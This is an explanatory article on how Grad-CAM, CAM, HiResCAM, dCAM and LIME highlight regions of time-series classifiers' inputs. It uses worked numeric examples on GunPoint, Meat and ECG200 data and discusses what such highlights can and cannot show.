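# Grad-CAM and LIME on time-series classifiers: what the highlighted regions of a plotted series tell a user

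## Time-series classifiers, plotted series and what a highlight claims

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage between two electrodes on a patient's chest, the vibration of an engine or the daily price of a share. A time-series classifier is a program that assigns such a sequence to one of several classes, such as "normal heartbeat" or "abnormal heartbeat". Many of these classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network chose a label by reading its weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that score how much each part of the input supposedly contributed to the label and show the scores as colours over the input. The result is called a highlight map, heat map or saliency map. Two of the best-known methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, became popular for use on photographs, and people now apply both to time series and to pictures of plotted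 time series.

### From measurements to a class score

A univariate series has one number at each time step. A multivariate series has several channels, each recording a different quantity, such as the twelve leads of a hospital electrocardiogram. In *Deep learning for time series classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018) describe the task as training a classifier on labelled examples to map a series to a probability for each class. They trained 8,730 networks on 97 datasets. Eighty-five of the datasets came from the UCR archive, the standard public collection of labelled time series, which also supplies much of the data in the cases below.

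Just before it outputs probabilities, the network computes one raw number per class, called the class score. This score can be negative or large. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters along the series. Take the six measurements 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1. The network multiplies the first three measurements by the corresponding weights, adds the products, then moves the filter one step along and repeats. The four results are 0, 3, 3 and 0, high where the curve climbs and zero where it is flat. This row of results is called a feature map. On a falling curve the same filter would give negative numbers, which networks usually set to zero, so this filter detects rises. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the feature maps help to separate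 the classes.

A layer contains many filters, each of which produces a feature map, and the next layer slides its own filters over those maps. Each value in a feature map depends on a limited stretch of the original series, called its receptive field. In the example, that stretch is three time steps, and a second layer of filters of the same length would widen it to five. Because deep layers have wider receptive fields, they can respond to longer shapes, but a highlight from a deep layer is also blurred in time.

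Many networks finish by replacing each feature map with its mean, a step called global average pooling, and computing the class scores from these means. The feature map 0, 3, 3, 0 has a mean of 1.5, and so does 3, 3, 0, 0, where the rise comes earlier. Averaging discards the position of the rise, so a method for showing where the evidence lay has to go back to the feature maps or test changes to the input.

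Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), measures how strongly a class score responds to each feature map, normally in the last convolutional layer. It then adds the maps together, weighted by those responses, and removes the negative values. The result, stretched to the size of the input, is a coarse map of the places that raised the score.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It switches parts of the input off at random, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's coefficients become the highlights.

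### Numbers, or a picture of the numbers

There are two ways to give a series to a network, and the highlights that come out are different objects.

A network can take the measurements themselves as input. Its filters then move only along time, and the highlight map is a row of scores. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) explains that in Grad-CAM and related methods, each value in the map gives the importance of one value in the series. The network never receives the plot's line, axes or background, which are added afterwards for the reader.

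*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews ways to draw the scores, including colouring the line, replacing it with coloured dots, shading the background behind it, and wrapping it in a coloured pipe that widens where the score is high. All of them can mislead a little. A colour scale that starts at white can make the line hard to see, and crowded dots cover one another. Less obviously, background shading covers the full height of the plot, although each score applies to a moment in time and has no vertical position.

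The other way is to draw the series first and feed the drawing to an image network. The highlight then lies on pixels, so its vertical position now means something, and it can fall where there is no measurement, such as on the white space above the curve, a gridline or a tick label. A highlight on white space may be legitimate, because empty space above a curve shows that the curve stayed low. But drawing choices become part of the input. The survey *Harnessing Vision Models for Time Series Analysis* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on whether legends, grids and tick labels help. One system it covers classified series just as well without them, while another detected anomalies better with grid-like lines added.

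Plotting a series can also reduce its time resolution. When a muscle recording of 1,500 time steps is drawn across a picture 224 pixels wide (a common input size for image networks), each column of pixels contains six or seven measurements, and a highlight cannot separate them.

### Why people draw series for networks

Researchers turn time series into images mainly to reuse networks already trained on huge collections of pictures, even though the network must then recover the numbers from a drawing. When they began doing this, nothing of comparable size and maturity existed for time series. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Time Series Analysis Benefit From Multiple Modalities?*, give this as the common motive and call line plots the most popular way of making the conversion. Ni and colleagues add that a row of pixels, like a series, is a sequence of continuous values, so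 a network trained on pictures may already have learned something about trends, periods and spikes. They also note that a plot gives people a more direct view of a series than a page of digits.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures along with text, have further encouraged the practice. In *TimeMaster*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to classify series from line plots and explain its answer in words. The model beat classical time-series models by more than 14.6 per cent on average across six real-world tasks. *From Consistency to Complementarity* (2026) compares how general models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro handle series given as text, as plots, and as both.

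It is unclear how much pictures of a series help a language model, though they are a popular input. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same series as digits and as images (line plots or spectrograms, which show frequencies over time). They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Pictures raised the average for Mistral from 0.272 to 0.354 and for Qwen from 0.259 to 0.326, while Llama stayed at 0.132. Uniform guessing scored 0.296, so the gains were small and left both models close to chance.

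The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal states, with digits and pictures together as input, and the averages rose to between 0.61 and 0.67. The same procedure on a network with random weights reached 0.583, so the higher averages do not show a great deal of hidden ability.

Findings on the resources needed to process plots seem contradictory because the papers make different comparisons. The survey by Ni and colleagues reports that pictures take fewer resources than long strings of digits. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026) compares both text and plots with a dedicated component that encodes the series directly, and warns that both inflate the input, often for limited gains.

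### Why a photograph is the easier case

The best-known Grad-CAM example uses a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Anyone can check this at a glance because they can already name what is highlighted.

Being able to name a highlighted region helps users even when the classifier is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's highlight for a husky misclassified as a wolf fell on the snow. Recognizing snow took no training in animal anatomy, and after seeing such highlights, 25 of 27 graduate students named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using, up from 12 before.

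Highlighting a rise in a curve doesn't name what the rise represents. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a heartbeat. A cardiologist reads a beat as a sequence of named events: the P wave, the sharp spike of the QRS complex, then the T wave. A map showing that "sample 137 was important" gives a location but not the pattern or its clinical meaning. In the paper's example, two samples have exactly the same height but belong to different waves, so a user can't tell what a highlight refers to from the sample's value alone.

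Cardiology has names for the parts of a heartbeat, but many series have no such names. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, observe that time series often lack obvious semantic features, so even simple importance scores are hard to interpret without knowledge of the field. Schlegel and Keim note that even experts find heat maps on series hard to read, partly because some methods give one time step a high score and its neighbour almost none, although one would expect a network to have learned shapes rather than single moments.

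### Four claims in one patch of colour

Suppose a stretch of a plotted heartbeat glows red and the classifier's label is "abnormal". A reader may take any of these from it:

1. The model used this place.
2. Changing this place would change the answer.
3. An expert would look here.
4. This place causes the outcome in the world.

The most modest of these claims is that the model used the highlighted region. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) mean this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* when they call heat maps "claims" about which parts of an input matter to a model's decision. The usual test is erasure, which involves removing the highlighted parts to see whether the decision changes, or removing the least highlighted parts to see whether it stays the same.

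Erasing a region, however, tests whether changing it would change the model's answer, which can differ from whether the model used it. If a recording contains two spikes and either one suffices for the label, the model may well use both, yet removing either one leaves the answer the same. The result also depends on what replaces the region. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) identifies the region that would most change the output "when replaced by plausible alternative values", because a crude replacement produces an image unlike anything in the training data.

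This problem is acute for time series. Menadjiev and colleagues point out that a stretch of an electrocardiogram has no standard "off" state, and that a flat line, noise or some other filler often dominates the resulting explanation. On artificial series, their method's highlights scored 0.872 for faithfulness when a generator filled the gaps with realistic signal, but −0.184 with a neutral filler. Anyone who claims that changing a region would change the classifier's answer should therefore say what replaced it.

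Comparing a highlight with where an expert would look may reveal nothing about the classifier. A cardiologist checking for a thickened left ventricle mainly reads the voltage of the QRS complex. A highlight there is reassuring, but a highlighting method that simply favoured tall spikes would produce the same result. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that conspicuous structure such as watermarks and sharp edges attracts importance whether or not it is informative. The work concerns photographs and similar images, but a line plot consists of little except sharp edges, so the worry seems to carry over.

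Highlights support the causal claim least. In the ventricle example, thicker heart muscle raises the voltage in the trace, but editing the trace would change only the classifier's answer, not the patient. A highlighted region need not even have a statistical link to the outcome. For example, one channel might record an engine's vibration plus hum from the power supply, while a second records the hum alone. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first. The hum channel then gets a strong highlight, which correctly shows that the model used it, even though it contains no information about the engine. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists LIME among the popular methods that give importance to suppressors.

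Readers, including researchers, easily confuse these claims. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how people interpret highlight maps for programs that play video games, and found that they treated bright regions as named concepts and the relations between regions as behaviour such as "aiming". Some of these interpretations were unfalsifiable, such as the claim that the program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

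### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness and plausibility are often confused. A highlight map is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible if it marks what a knowledgeable person would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg, who draw this distinction for language models, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other.

*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports an experiment on GunPoint, a UCR dataset of hand movements in which an actor either draws a gun or points a finger. The network learned to classify the series by a spike instead of by the movement. A highlight on the spike would therefore be faithful, though it would look absurd to anyone who knows what the data record, while a highlight on the lifting of the hand would look sensible but misrepresent how the network decides.

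An unfaithful highlight that looks sensible is more dangerous than one that looks wrong, because nobody has a reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who rate a highlight as good are rating its plausibility. If they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and assessing it for a particular model, task and kind of input, since every explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a mismatch.

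## Grad-CAM on a motion series: gun or pointing finger

Each recording in GunPoint, a UCR dataset of hand movements, gives the horizontal position of an actor's right hand at 150 time steps. In some recordings the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims it at a target for about a second, puts it back and lowers the hand. In the others the actor makes the same motions but points an index finger instead of a gun. According to Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, one man and one woman performed both actions, and the dataset leaves out vertical position because it was closely correlated with horizontal position.

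Both the gun and the pointing recordings look like a flat-topped hill when plotted, because the hand moves out, holds still and comes back. The data record the hand's path but not the gun, so a highlight can at most show which parts of that path affected the label.

### From the class score to the map

Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, tested two convolutional networks that have since become standard on UCR data. The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers. The residual network (ResNet) has nine, arranged in three blocks, with shortcuts that carry each block's input around it. Both end with global average pooling and a final layer that computes the class scores, so one can trace a score back exactly to positions in the feature maps.

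Let A₁(t), A₂(t) and so on be the values of the feature maps at position t, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights that the last layer gives these maps for the class "gun". The network averages each feature map over time and adds up the weighted averages:

score = w₁ × (mean of A₁) + w₂ × (mean of A₂) + …

The result is the same if one first adds up the weighted feature maps, position by position, and takes the mean at the end. The row of numbers just before that final mean is the class activation map, or CAM:

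CAM(t) = w₁A₁(t) + w₂A₂(t) + …

Researchers had devised CAM for photographs, and Wang and colleagues carried it over to time series.

Take a tiny network with two feature maps of four positions each, (0, 2, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2), and weights of 1 and −0.5. The first position gets 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the whole map is (−0.5, 1.5, 4, −1). Its mean is 1. Computing the score in the network's own order gives the same number: the feature maps have means of 1.5 and 1, and 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. (Many networks also add a constant at the end, which belongs to no position and does not appear in the map.)

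CAM needs a network with this ending because it takes its weights from the last layer. Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, which exist for any convolutional network. The gradient at one position of a feature map is how much the class score changes per unit of a small increase in the value there. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions in each feature map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps as CAM does.

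When a network averages its feature maps, raising one of a map's four values by 1 raises the mean by a quarter, so the score's gradient at every position is a quarter of that map's weight. The Grad-CAM weights in the example are therefore 0.25 and −0.125, and the Grad-CAM map is (−0.125, 0.375, 1, −0.25). This is the CAM divided by four, and the factor disappears once software rescales the map for display. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) prove more generally, for images, that CAM and Grad-CAM agree up to a constant on networks with this ending.

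For FCN and ResNet, the raw Grad-CAM map is an exact breakdown of the class score. This is good support for the modest claim that the model used a particular part of the series, but users rarely see the raw map.

### Three steps between the raw map and the colours

After adding up the maps, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and in a photograph the negative pixels probably belong to other objects. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object and located it less well.

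This reasoning fits a picture with a cat in one corner and a dog in another, but a GunPoint recording contains a single movement, and the moments that lower the score for "gun" are likely to be the ones that raise the score for "pointing". In the example, the fourth position lowered the class score, but after the cut it looks the same as a position with no effect. The mean of the cut CAM is 1.375, which no longer equals the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues recover the evidence against a class by reversing the sign of the gradients, which leaves only that evidence in the map. In the example, the first and fourth positions remain, with the fourth twice as strong as the first.

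The next step is rescaling, usually so that the largest value becomes 1. Software can also map the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1 without cutting off the negatives first, a procedure called min–max scaling. The two procedures give different colours for the same network and the same series:

| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | −0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −1 |
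| Grad-CAM before the cut | −0.125 | 0.375 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Negatives removed, largest value set to 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| Min–max scaling, negatives kept | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With min–max scaling, a position with no effect would get 0.2 here, so it would look brighter than the first position, which lowered the score. The darkest colour then marks the strongest evidence against the class, but a reader will naturally take it to mean "unimportant".

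Rescaling each series separately removes information about how strong the evidence was. If every number in the raw map were a hundred times smaller, the colours would be identical. A recording that the model barely classified as "gun" can therefore show the same red as one it classified with near certainty. The colours can rank the moments within one recording, but they cannot show that one recording contained more evidence than another.

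Scaling can make it hard to compare the colours of two maps. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to judge whether patients performed rehabilitation exercises well. (The lead author is not the Ismail Fawaz of the 2018 review.) They show two recordings that the network labelled "performed well", one of them wrongly, and observe stronger colours on the one it got right. But they apply min–max scaling to the maps. If they scaled each recording separately, both maps run from 0 to 1, and the paler one may only have a narrower peak.

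The last step is to stretch the scores to the length of the original series. FCN and ResNet don't need this step because they keep the length throughout, so GunPoint's 150 measurements yield 150 scores. Other networks shorten the series. Time Le-Net, one of the designs that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared, reduces the length by a factor of eight, which would leave about 18 scores for a GunPoint recording. Interpolating these back to 150 produces smooth transitions that look like detail but add no information.

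Image networks produce even coarser maps. The last feature maps of VGG, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, measure 14 by 14 cells. If a GunPoint plot filled the width of the picture, each cell would cover almost eleven time steps. The same coarseness limits the maps laid over printed electrocardiograms.

### A red patch that favours both classes

Even the raw map is an incomplete answer to a question like "gun or pointing?", because it breaks down only one class score, while the label depends on which score is higher.

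Suppose the tiny network gives the class "pointing" the weights 1 and 0.5. The map for "pointing" is then (0.5, 2.5, 4, 1), with a mean of 2, so the network predicts "pointing". The third position has the highest value in both maps, but it contributes 4 to each and so doesn't affect the choice between them. Subtracting the "gun" map from the "pointing" map gives (1, 1, 0, 2), which shows that the fourth position contributed most to the choice of "pointing" over "gun". The fourth position gets only 0.25 in the ordinary "pointing" map after rescaling.

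The subtraction is valid because the raw maps are sums, and it takes almost no extra computation. It seems the better default for a two-class problem, though the classic CAM and Grad-CAM formulas compute a map for one class at a time.

### How much of the movement one highlight covers

Each value in a feature map depends on every time step in its receptive field. When filters advance one step at a time, each layer widens the receptive field by its filter length minus one. FCN's filter lengths are 8, 5 and 3, so a value in its last layer covers 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 time steps. ResNet uses the same three lengths three times in a row, so a value in its last layer covers 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 time steps.

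On GunPoint, those figures are about 9 and 27 per cent of the recording. If an FCN map highlights one time step, the pattern responsible may lie up to roughly seven steps away in either direction. For ResNet, the range is roughly twenty steps, so a highlight near the top of the slope could have come from something at the bottom.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give a receptive field of 235 time steps for Inception, a later and more accurate network that also ends in averaging. This is longer than the entire GunPoint recording, so a single bright step in an Inception map could in principle reflect anything the hand did during it, although the map would look as precise as FCN's.

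Normalisation also causes a subtler leak. The UCR archive stores most series with each recording already shifted and scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an actor aims for longer, the recording's original mean rises, so the hand's resting position becomes a lower number after normalisation. A 14-step window at the very start of the recording therefore contains some information about what happened later.

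Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer would narrow the receptive field. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of a ResNet separated the classes much less well, and the exact breakdown of the score holds only for the last convolutional layer.

### What breaks when the network flattens its feature maps

Everything so far assumes that the network averages its feature maps. A network can instead flatten them into one long row of values and give each value its own weight. Timing then matters, because a small bump before the hand goes up can count towards "gun", while the same bump after the hand comes down can count against it.

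The smallest example has one feature map, (2, 1), and one weight for each position, −1 and 3. The class score is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1. The first position lowers the score by 2 and the second raises it by 3.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients −1 and 3 to get 1, then multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives (2, 1). The brightest highlight is on the position that counted against the class. Removing negative values does not help, because both values are positive. Since Grad-CAM uses only one weight per feature map, it can keep the map's pattern or invert it, but it cannot weight two positions differently.

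Draelos and Carin propose a repair called HiResCAM. It skips the averaging and multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient before adding up the maps. In the example, this gives the true contributions, (−2, 3). They prove that HiResCAM gives the true contributions for any network in which a single layer of weights follows the last convolutional layer, and that it reduces to CAM on networks with global average pooling.

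They also measured the distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions, using photographs of 20 kinds of object and two networks that flatten their feature maps. The distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by definition, because the true contributions are the HiResCAM map, so the experiment is not an independent test of HiResCAM. It does show that the error in Grad-CAM occurs in trained networks and not only in toy examples.

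More worryingly, when Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods, the workers found the Grad-CAM highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. For sofas, workers judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. On these networks, the less faithful map usually looked more plausible, so someone choosing a method by its pictures would usually have chosen the wrong one.

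HiResCAM's guarantee covers only positions in the last feature maps, so despite the "high resolution" in its name, the blur of the receptive field remains. The guarantee also does not hold if the network has more layers between the flattened maps and the output, as three of the nine networks in the review by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues do, including Time Le-Net. For such networks, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM comes with a proof. A fourth network, Time-CNN, connects its flattened maps directly to the output, so HiResCAM would suit it.

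On most UCR datasets, a user who wants a trustworthy map can choose ResNet or FCN, which both use global average pooling, without losing accuracy. ResNet had the best accuracy of the nine networks on 50 of the 85 univariate datasets, and FCN came second overall.

### What the maps showed

Wang and colleagues published the first such maps for time series, though on other datasets, including CBF, a set of artificial curves in three shapes. The highlight fell on a sharp drop for one class, on a sharp rise and the gentle decline after it for another, and mainly on a long plateau in the middle for the third. They judged these highlights by eye, and each makes sense for its shape.

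The GunPoint maps appear in the 2018 review by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who chose the dataset partly because FCN and ResNet both classify it almost perfectly. This let them check whether two accurate networks reach the same answer for the same reasons. For each network, they coloured every training series in both classes with its CAM.

The two networks highlighted nearly the same places, mainly the steep parts of the curve, where the hand was moving quickly, and left the plateaus blue. The most distinctive spot in the "gun" recordings was a small bump at the lower left, before the hand rises. The bump may well show the hand reaching for the holster, but that interpretation comes from knowing how the actors moved, not from the map.

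The review also compares the maps with an older method that searches for shapelets, short stretches of curve whose presence separates the classes. Ye and Keogh had found in 2011 that the best single shapelet for GunPoint lies at about time step 120, where the actor lowers the arm. The networks' maps highlighted that stretch in some recordings, but they also highlighted the raising of the arm. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks found more shapes that separate the classes. They cannot tell which method found the better shapes, since all the methods classify GunPoint about equally well.

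The red stretches contributed most to the class score, give or take 7 steps for FCN and 20 for ResNet. They are not an artefact of Grad-CAM's averaged gradients, because both networks end in averaging. The review describes blue as "almost no contribution", but if the colour scale begins at the lowest value in the map, the blue plateaus can also mark evidence against the class. Neither colour shows what separated "gun" from "pointing", because each map covers only one class score. The steep rise of the arm, which both movements share, might have raised both scores.

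The maps also do not establish that flattening the bump would change the label. A CAM breaks down the network's score for this recording as it stands. Editing the recording changes every window that overlaps the edit, and the new values then pass through nonlinear layers. On photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of covering patches of the image and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for the other methods they tried, but it is weak evidence that a highlight predicts the effect of an edit.

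These findings hold for the networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained. The GunPoint network that relied on a spike worked differently.

### Two networks that disagreed

FCN and ResNet did not differ on GunPoint, so Ismail Fawaz and colleagues turned to Meat, a UCR dataset of infrared spectra from chicken, pork and turkey. A spectrum is not strictly a time series, but a classifier can treat it as one. ResNet was 97 per cent accurate on Meat, compared with 83 per cent for FCN.

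ResNet's maps also had sharp patches of dark red and dark blue, while FCN's had broad areas of green and yellow. A bump at the right-hand end of the pork and turkey curves was red in FCN's maps, although both meats have it, and blue in ResNet's. The review concludes that ResNet filters out uninformative regions "with a higher confidence", which "probably explains" its better accuracy.

The maps do not fully support this conclusion. Rescaling removes the size of the scores, so a map with more dark red and dark blue has more contrast but does not show that the network was more confident. If the shared bump raises the scores for pork and turkey equally, it will be red in both maps without making the network confuse the two. It might even help the network tell them from chicken, if chicken lacks the bump. To find out whether the bump caused FCN's mistakes, one would have to subtract the turkey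 map from the pork map on the misclassified samples, or change the bump and run the network again.

*Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* assumes that a worse classifier yields worse maps, and it excludes datasets on which published networks score below 60 per cent. Draelos and Carin warn against blaming the map when it looks wrong, because a correct map will look wrong if the model relies on the wrong thing. The two positions are compatible because maps have different uses. The 2025 paper uses them to discover hidden subclasses in the data, and an inaccurate classifier is a poor guide to those. Someone debugging FCN on Meat wants to see what the network wrongly relies on, so they need its map even though the network is inaccurate.

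### Several channels, one row of scores

GunPoint has one channel. If it had also kept the hand's vertical position, CAM would still have produced a single row of 150 scores.

The cause is in the first layer, where each filter normally spans all the channels of a multivariate series. The filter multiplies the values in every channel by its weights and adds the results. If the sum at some moment is 5, the later layers contain no record of whether it came from 1 + 4 or 5 + 0. CAM uses the feature maps of the last layer, which have a time axis but no channel axis.

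This can be a serious loss for a user. The rehabilitation recordings of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues track 18 joints in three dimensions, which makes 54 channels. Their map shows when the patient's posture mattered to the label, but not whether the knee or the shoulder mattered. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a badminton racket with motion sensors. CAM marks the same window of time in all six channels, so it cannot show which aspect of the stroke makes it a smash.

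One remedy is to slide every filter along one channel at a time, which keeps the channels separate to the end. Boniol and colleagues call the resulting map cCAM. But because no filter combines channels, the network cannot learn that, say, two sensors must peak at the same moment.

Their own method, dCAM, keeps the filters that span all channels and recovers the channel information by shuffling:

1. The network receives several copies of the series, one for each channel, with the channels in a different order each time. For three channels the orders are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Each copy gets its own row in the map.
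2. After training, the method shuffles the channels at random, typically 100 times, and computes the map for every shuffle without retraining.
3. For each channel and each moment, it works out the average map value when the channel was in first place, in second place, and so on.
4. It calculates how much these averages vary, and multiplies the variance by the overall average for that moment.

The third and fourth steps rely on a filter having a fixed weight for each place. If moving a channel to another place makes no difference, its content at that moment was probably irrelevant. Suppose the averages for one channel are 2, 2 and 2, and those for another are 6, 0 and 0. Both have a mean of 2, but their variances are 0 and 8, so dCAM highlights only the second channel. This inference is clever, but the values no longer add up to the class score, which is the property that made CAM attractive.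 The variance is also the same whether a channel's content pushed the map up or down.

Boniol and colleagues tested the methods on series in which they had planted short patterns, so they knew which points a map should highlight. In the easier series, the classes differed in whether two channels contained a planted pattern, so the network could distinguish them using single channels. In the harder series, both classes contained patterns but differed in whether two of them occurred at the same time. The table gives the results for series built from StarLightCurves, a UCR dataset of the brightness of stars. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when the map ranks all planted points above all others.

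| Planted difference | Channels | CAM | cCAM | dCAM | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern within single channels | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Pattern within single channels | 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Timing across channels | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Timing across channels | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All three methods use versions of ResNet here. When single channels are enough to tell the classes apart, cCAM beats dCAM by a wide margin. When the relation between channels matters, cCAM does no better than chance and dCAM is the only one of the three that works, until the number of channels grows too large. With 100 channels, the network behind dCAM classified only 56 per cent of these harder series correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing, so a map could show very little. To choose between the methods, a user has to know in advance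 whether the classes differ within single channels or in the relation between them, which is often what the user needs the map to show.

Outside such experiments, nobody knows which parts of the series the map should highlight. Boniol and colleagues suggest checking what share of the shuffled versions the network still classifies correctly. If the share is low, the map is probably wrong, though a high share doesn't guarantee that it is right.

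They then applied dCAM to recordings of surgeons stitching a wound with a robot that has 76 sensors. The network separated novices, intermediates and experts with 100 per cent accuracy. For the novices, the highlights fell mainly on the angle of the grippers in the surgeon's hands and the rotation of the tools, and hardly at all on speed. These highlights were strong when the right hand helped to tighten the suture.

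A surgical instructor could use the highlight on the gripper angle, whereas a plain CAM would have shown only the time. But the dataset has 39 recordings, and each test used about eight of them. With 76 channels and so few surgeons, many rules could separate the groups perfectly, and the network needed to find only one. The highlight points to the rule this network found. It does not show that speed is unimportant to surgical skill, or that a novice who held the grippers differently would stitch any better.

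## LIME on a heartbeat: switching segments off

Unlike Grad-CAM, LIME works on any kind of classifier. ECG200, a UCR dataset, is a good example for explaining the method because each series is a single heartbeat, 96 time steps long. The classifier labels the beat as normal or ischaemic (part of the heart muscle is short of blood). Some papers call the abnormal class myocardial infarction, or heart attack. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg use such a beat to explain LIMESegment, an adaptation of LIME to time series (Sivill and Flach, 2022).

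### From a beat to a coloured beat

LIME goes through these steps:

1. It cuts the beat into segments, which are runs of consecutive time steps. The Würzburg example has four.
2. It draws random masks, lists of ones and zeros with one entry per segment. The mask (1, 1, 1, 0) keeps the first three segments and switches the last one off.
3. For each mask it builds a copy of the beat, with substitute values in the switched-off segments.
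4. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of one class, say "ischaemic".
5. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original beat.
6. It fits the surrogate, a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from the mask.
7. It colours each segment according to its coefficient in the surrogate.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as a minimisation:

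ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the beat, f is the classifier and g is a candidate surrogate. The explanation ξ(x) is the candidate with the lowest total. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, and L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier on the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all copies z, and z′ is the mask that produced z. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. A copy at distance σ from the original has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

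For text and photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of non-zero coefficients so users see a short list of words or image patches. A heartbeat split into four segments hardly needs this cap. LIMESegment uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly towards zero.

Suppose the segment with the QRS spike gets a coefficient of 0.3 for "ischaemic". This means the classifier gave "ischaemic" a probability roughly 0.3 higher for copies that kept the original spike than for copies in which it was replaced. The coefficient therefore bears directly on whether changing that segment would change the classifier's answer. But the colours don't show that the coefficient depends on what replaced the spike, or that it is an average over copies in which other segments were often replaced too.

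### Two segments and four masks

The smallest useful example is a heartbeat with two segments, one containing the QRS spike and the other the T wave. Suppose both look abnormal, and switching a segment off replaces it with a fill that looks normal. Consider two classifiers that output 1 for "ischaemic", one that does so if at least one segment is abnormal and another that does so only if both are.

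| QRS segment | T-wave segment | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 |
| off | on | 1 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

If all four copies have equal weight, a segment's coefficient is the mean output with the segment on minus the mean output with it off. For the QRS segment, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if either segment suffices, and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if both are needed. The calculation is the same for the T-wave segment. LIME therefore produces the same highlights for a classifier that needs only one of the segments as for a classifier that needs both.

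Only the intercept, the surrogate's prediction with every segment switched off, differs. It is 0.25 if either segment is enough and −0.25 if both are needed, but a highlight map does not show it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits. This is good advice in general, but it does not help here because the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance in both cases.

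LIME normally gives more weight to copies near the original, which separates the two cases. Suppose the intact beat has weight 1, a copy with one segment off has weight r, and a copy with both off has weight r². The weighted regression then gives each segment a coefficient of r/(1 + r) if either segment suffices and 1/(1 + r) if both are needed.

| Weight r of a copy with one segment off | Coefficients if either suffices | Coefficients if both are needed |
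|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

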